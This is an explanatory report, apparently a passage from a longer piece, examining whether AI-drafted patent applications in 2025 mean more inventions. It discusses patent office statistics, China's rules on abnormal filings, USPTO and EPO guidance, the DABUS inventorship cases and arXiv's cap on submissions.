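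Even an accurate detector would measure how many applicants use AI, not how many applications exist because of it. If a company that files 100 applications a year starts drafting them all with AI and still files 100, it adds nothing to growth. A better test would be to compare applicants of similar size in the same field and see whether those whose texts show signs of AI increased their filings faster. Even that comparison could mislead, because companies that already plan to file more have more reason to buy drafting software.

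## Whether more applications mean more inventions

Even if someone could identify all the applications filed in 2025 because of AI, people would still disagree about whether to welcome them. Optimists see inventors who could never afford an attorney finally getting protection, while critics see more filings for examiners to read and competitors to work around.

### The same application seen from two sides

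Optimists are pleased by cases like the engineer with the bicycle lock. Without a chatbot to do most of the writing, a small company may well sell the lock without legal protection and have it copied by a larger company. Many of the Australians who filed without an attorney in 2025 were new to the patent system.

Optimists also value disclosure. Offices normally publish an application even if they never grant a patent, unless the applicant has withdrawn it. Other engineers can still learn how the lock works from a refused application, and its publication stops anyone else from patenting the same lock, so the public gets the idea without giving up any freedom to use it.

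Critics see publication as part of the problem. If an application publishes a chatbot's descriptions of a hundred latches that nobody has built, and another engineer gets one of them to work two years later, an examiner may find that her latch isn't new. An earlier document defeats a claim to the same invention only if it would enable a skilled reader to make it. But American examiners may presume that it would, and the later inventor then has to show otherwise. Pending applications also create uncertainty, because competitors can't know which claims will be granted.

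The argument about access seems stronger than the one about disclosure. Anyone who only wants to publish an idea can post it online for free, and other engineers learn little from an untested description.

### Grants, refusals and withdrawals

Examination should separate inventions from mere applications, but offices have not yet examined most of the applications filed in 2025. China's office takes 15 months on average, and the American office usually takes more than two years. In Japan, applicants have three years to request an examination, so whoever filed the applications in the December 2025 surge can wait until December 2028 to request one. The first decisions will not be representative, because many will be on applications for which the applicant requested faster examination.

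The latest worldwide figures cover decisions made in 2024, mostly on applications filed before AI could draft them well, so they serve as a baseline. The table shows outcomes at four offices, using WIPO's data. China's shares are partly estimated from its counts of grants and withdrawals. The last Japanese figure and the refusal figures for Brazil and Britain were calculated by subtraction.

| Office | Granted | Refused | Withdrawn or abandoned |
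|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 75.5% | 22.9% | 1.6% |
| China | about 62% | 29.6% | about 8% |
| Brazil | 47.8% | 13.9% | 38.3% |
| United Kingdom | 44.9% | about 0% | 55.1% |

In Britain, applicants usually let an application lapse if they can't overcome the examiner's objections. In Japan, an applicant who ignores the objections receives a refusal. The same application would therefore count as withdrawn in Britain and refused in Japan. Australia granted 99% of the applications it processed, which probably reflects how it counts lapsed applications more than the quality of Australian inventions. WIPO warns against treating these shares as grant rates, and a refusal may not be final.

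Comparing one office with itself over several years is more useful. If the share of refusals in China rose well above 29.6% once examiners reached the applications filed in 2025, that would suggest weaker applications, unless CNIPA had also become stricter. The number of grants is less informative because it depends on how many examiners an office has. China issued 123,980 more patents in 2024 than in 2023, and the United States issued 4,570 more, but neither increase is good evidence of what applicants were inventing at the time.

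Renewals show what a patent is worth to its owner, who must pay fees to keep it in force. WIPO's data from 85 offices suggest that about 35% of granted patents last at least ten years from filing, and about 17% last the full 20. For applications filed in 2025, the ten-year figure will be available in 2035. Even then, some owners will have paid for other reasons, such as keeping a Chinese tax status.

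### Counting inventions instead of applications

Patent families come closest to a count of inventions, and their yearly growth differs from that of applications. According to WIPO's full report for 2025, applications rose 1.5% in 2020 while families rose 8.8%. In 2021, applications rose 3.6% and families fell 0.4%. Timing probably explains part of the mismatch, since foreign applications often come later. Over 2020 to 2022 as a whole, applications grew by about 7% and families by about 10%, so counting applications would not have overstated the growth in inventions. But a single year's growth in applications, such as the 6% in 2025, is a poor guide to growth in inventions.

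WIPO's counts of patent families can lag by up to three years. The edition with the 2024 application total had family counts only up to 2022, so a comparable count for 2025 may not appear until 2028. Even that count will not show whether more applications mean more inventions, because grouping applications into families removes duplicates but still counts an untested latch design from a chatbot as one family, the same as a new battery.

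Foreign-oriented patent families, which include an application outside the applicant's own country, are a better sign of value. Chinese applicants created nearly 70% of all families in 2022, but only 12.4% of foreign-oriented families in 2020 and 2021. American applicants created 6.8% of all families and 20.6% of the foreign-oriented ones. Some of this contrast reflects the size of China's home market, since a company that sells its locks only in China doesn't need a German patent. Still, the gap is too wide to treat equal numbers of Chinese and American families as equal amounts of invention.

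### Queues and longer texts

WIPO estimates that 4.7 million applications were pending worldwide in 2024, 3.6% more than a year earlier. The table lists the five offices that reported the most pending applications and compares each office's total with the number of applications it received that year.

| Office | Pending | Received in 2024 | Stock in years of filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 1.2 million | 603,194 | 2.0 |
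| Japan | 804,935 | 306,855 | 2.6 |
| European Patent Office | 695,918 | 199,402 | 3.5 |
| South Korea | 394,184 | 246,245 | 1.6 |
| Germany | 367,880 | 59,262 | 6.2 |

Germany's six years overstate how far behind its examiners are, because applicants there have seven years to request an examination and many wait to see whether the product sells. In South Korea, more than 70% of pending applications are waiting for such a request. The American office examines applications without a request, so its pending applications are closer to a real backlog, though some are waiting for the applicant to reply to an examiner.

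The worldwide estimate also leaves out China, because WIPO had only partial data. This is a serious gap because the Chinese office received about 49% of the world's applications in 2025, based on the regional shares Xinhua reported.

Outside China, applications grew by only about 1.2% in 2024, but the number pending grew by 3.6%. A backlog grows whenever offices finish fewer applications than they receive, even if filings barely rise, so the increase before 2025 can be explained without AI. AI could add to the backlog from now on. The extra 51,600 applications Japan's office received in December 2025 equal about 6% of its pending applications, although the applicants may never request examination of all of them.

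Longer applications would also add to examiners' work. A long description can give engineers more to learn from, or it can just add pages of variations on one idea that an examiner must still read. Some offices charge for length, including the EPO, which charges for every page after the 35th.

In the one direct comparison, AI wrote shorter patent descriptions than humans did, on average. *Towards Automated Quality Assurance of Patent Specifications* (Chai, Wang and Wang, 2025) compared the descriptions in 80 patents published before ChatGPT with new ones that two commercial drafting tools wrote for the same inventions. The human descriptions averaged about 5,330 words, Eureka's 4,577 and MindFlowing's 2,756, though a user could presumably ask for longer ones.

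The human texts mostly had small errors such as typos. The AI texts had more structural defects, such as descriptions that didn't match the drawings and references to the wrong part. Structural defects matter more because they may leave an examiner or a judge unable to tell which part a claim refers to. But Chai and colleagues compared finished patents with AI drafts that no attorney had corrected. They also work for Patsnap, which sells Eureka, and were presenting a system for finding such defects. Their results describe what happens when an applicant files the first draft, as critics fear inexperienced applicants will.

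### China's rules on abnormal applications

China's patent office, CNIPA, calls applications that don't come from real research "abnormal" and has particularly detailed rules against them. The current rules, in force since January 2024, cover fabricated test results, groups of applications for obviously the same invention, and several applications filed by someone who did no research and can't explain why. They also cover inventions whose content was mainly generated at random by a computer.

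The clause on computers is older than generative AI. An earlier version of the rules, *关于规范专利申请行为的若干规定（2017）* from CNIPA (国家知识产权局), barred multiple applications for product shapes, patterns or colors that a computer had generated at random. CNIPA's 2021 rules extended this to inventions in general, but still referred to multiple applications. The current rules drop that condition, so a single application can break them.

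What the clause covers depends largely on the word "random". A program that shuffles parts from a list and files every combination clearly falls under it. An engineer who asks a chatbot for latch designs, builds three and patents the best one probably doesn't. It is less clear whether the clause covers a company that files 500 untested suggestions, but CNIPA could instead use another clause, the one on applicants without real research.

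The office can act at any stage, including when it handles an international application. An owner can also lose a patent after grant for a breach of good faith. But according to National Law Review, anyone who challenges a patent on that ground must supply the evidence and explain what the applicant did wrong.

A case from Shanxi province shows the kind of fraud the rules have to stop. Wu Ke (吴珂, 2026) describes it in *重拳出击！坚决斩断专利造假黑灰产业链*, an article for the newspaper China Intellectual Property News. A man named Xu bought identity documents online, used them to open more than 5,000 company accounts in the electronic filing system, and then sold the accounts. Within about a year, companies linked to some of the accounts had filed 14,000 applications through more than 200 patent agencies. One agency in Hefei bought nine company identities for 320 yuan (about $45) each and filed 57 fabricated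 applications in their names.

Companies bought such patents to obtain official qualifications, and individuals paid to have their names added as inventors because it helped them get promoted. Since 2025 CNIPA has revoked the licenses of 108 agencies and 47 patent agents, many of them in connection with this case.

Wu attributes none of this to AI, and the trade evidently operated without it. One agent who lost his license had filed about 80 applications in six months with considerable effort. Examiners granted none, and he didn't recover what he had paid for the identities. A language model could have saved him most of the effort, but it wouldn't have got the applications granted. As long as buyers want granted patents, refusals limit this business even when the text costs nothing to produce.

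### What applicants may do with AI

The American and European offices let applicants use AI and hold them responsible for the result. In guidance from April 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) imposed no general duty to disclose the use of AI, but applicants must disclose it where it affects whether they can get the patent, for example because no person really invented what a claim covers. Whoever signs a document must first make a reasonable check of its contents, and software cannot sign. The USPTO also warns against putting unpublished inventions into tools that may pass them on.

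The EPO's examination guidelines make applicants and their representatives responsible for what they submit, whether or not an AI tool helped to prepare it.

These rules put more pressure on attorneys than on people who file alone. An attorney who submits made-up technical details risks a professional penalty, while a first-time applicant who uses a chatbot mainly risks wasting the fees on a useless patent. Neither office makes every applicant declare the use of AI, so neither can count the applications that AI helped to write.

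### AI on the examiner's side

Patent offices are also using AI to search for earlier documents, which should help with thin applications if the closest earlier document is easy to find. In October 2025 the USPTO began a pilot in which software runs this search before an examiner sees the application. The applicant receives a list of up to ten documents and can narrow the claims or abandon the application early. The EPO uses AI to sort applications by technology and to suggest documents to its examiners.

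China's intellectual property office, CNIPA, published its examination plan for 2026 to 2030 on 3 November 2026. The plan includes a project called "AI + examination". Liu Yinliang, a law professor at Peking University quoted by 每经网, expects AI to take over much of the routine work and help examiners search across languages and technical fields.

According to the same plan, CNIPA closed more than 95% of its patent examinations and reviews accurately in the previous five years, even as it worked faster. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether AI improves accuracy, because the figures predate the new project. CNIPA also measured its own accuracy. Offices have published little evidence of how much AI improves their decisions.

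Chai and colleagues' automated checking system found 95.6% of the mismatches between text and drawings that human experts had marked, and 78.1% of its warnings were correct. It found about 82% of the most serious technical problems, with roughly one false warning in four. Applicants could use such a tool to fix drafts, and offices could use it to send back flawed applications. But it can't establish whether an invention is new, which requires a search, or whether it works, which requires physical testing.

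### The rule that a human must invent

Most patent systems accept only humans as inventors. The main test of this rule came from Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist who filed applications in several countries for a food container and a flashing light. He named his AI system, DABUS, as the inventor of both and said no person had devised them.

Thaler lost at the EPO's board of appeal in 2021, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023. An Australian judge accepted DABUS as an inventor in 2021, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. South Africa granted Thaler a patent, though its patent office doesn't examine whether an invention is new. In 2024, Germany's highest civil court allowed an application that named Thaler himself as the inventor and added that he had used DABUS.

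These rulings left open how much a person has to contribute when AI helps. In February 2024 the USPTO issued guidance applying its test for joint inventors, under which each person must have made a significant contribution. It replaced that guidance in November 2025 and now treats AI as a tool, like laboratory equipment. Someone who worked alone with AI must have conceived the invention, meaning that he or she had a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working thing. The USPTO applies the test for joint inventors only when more than one person was involved.

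According to the Chinese law firm AFD China, China's patent office, CNIPA, similarly distinguishes AI-assisted inventions from AI-generated ones, to which no person has made a substantial contribution. Its example of an AI-assisted invention is a new drug compound found with the help of AI that identifies binding sites on a protein, and its example of an AI-generated one is a food container, apparently a reference to DABUS.

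Since January 2026, CNIPA's examination guidelines have also required applicants to give identity details for every inventor, and they bar applicants from listing an AI system as an inventor. But examiners generally don't check whether the named person invented anything unless evidence suggests they didn't. The identity requirement seems better suited to stopping the sale of inventors' names than to detecting AI.

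The inventorship rule therefore does little to limit the number of applications. It doesn't govern who writes the text, so an engineer who conceived a lock remains its inventor even if a chatbot drafts every page. The rule is a problem for someone who types "invent a better lock" and files the answer unchanged, because that person may not have conceived anything. An examiner will rarely find out, but a competitor might, years later in court, if the patent is valuable enough to fight over. A drug company thus has good reason to record what its chemists contributed, while someone filing hundreds of speculative applications faces much less risk.

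### What happened at arXiv

Scientific publishing shows what can happen when AI makes documents easier to produce and submitting them is free. arXiv is an online repository where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, growing about 10% a year, and roughly doubled again over the next two, growing about 40% a year.

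The September submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, roughly one for every four or five papers. Boboris explains that moderators used to rely on a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, which may no longer hold because of AI. On 1 October arXiv capped each submitter at two papers a month, calling this a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

Avasthi (2026), a scientist who used Claude to organize her complaints and ideas into a blog post, objects that arXiv's cap on submissions per author limits the pace of science to what its moderators can handle in their free time. In her view, research done with AI is still human research, because people choose the questions and judge the results. Optimists could say the same about patents. A cap per person also restricts prolific and careless researchers alike. The cap hasn't stopped submissions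 from growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October, the first month of the cap. Many more people may be submitting one or two papers each.

Patent applications, by comparison, grew by 6% in 2025. Fees are an obvious reason for the difference. Posting a paper on arXiv is free, while a large company pays $2,000 in basic charges for each American patent application, excluding attorney fees. Australia's provisional applications are cheap, which makes them more comparable to arXiv papers, and the number filed without an attorney more than doubled in a year.

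Fees also give patent offices an alternative to a cap. Offices can charge more for extra claims and repeated filings, as the USPTO did in January 2025, and use the money to hire examiners, although new examiners need years of training. arXiv depends on volunteers and has no such income from submissions, so it has more reason than patent offices to worry about the number of submissions. Patent offices have more reason to worry about each mistake, because a wrongly granted patent lets its owner threaten competitors with a lawsuit, while a poor arXiv paper mostly wastes its readers' time.
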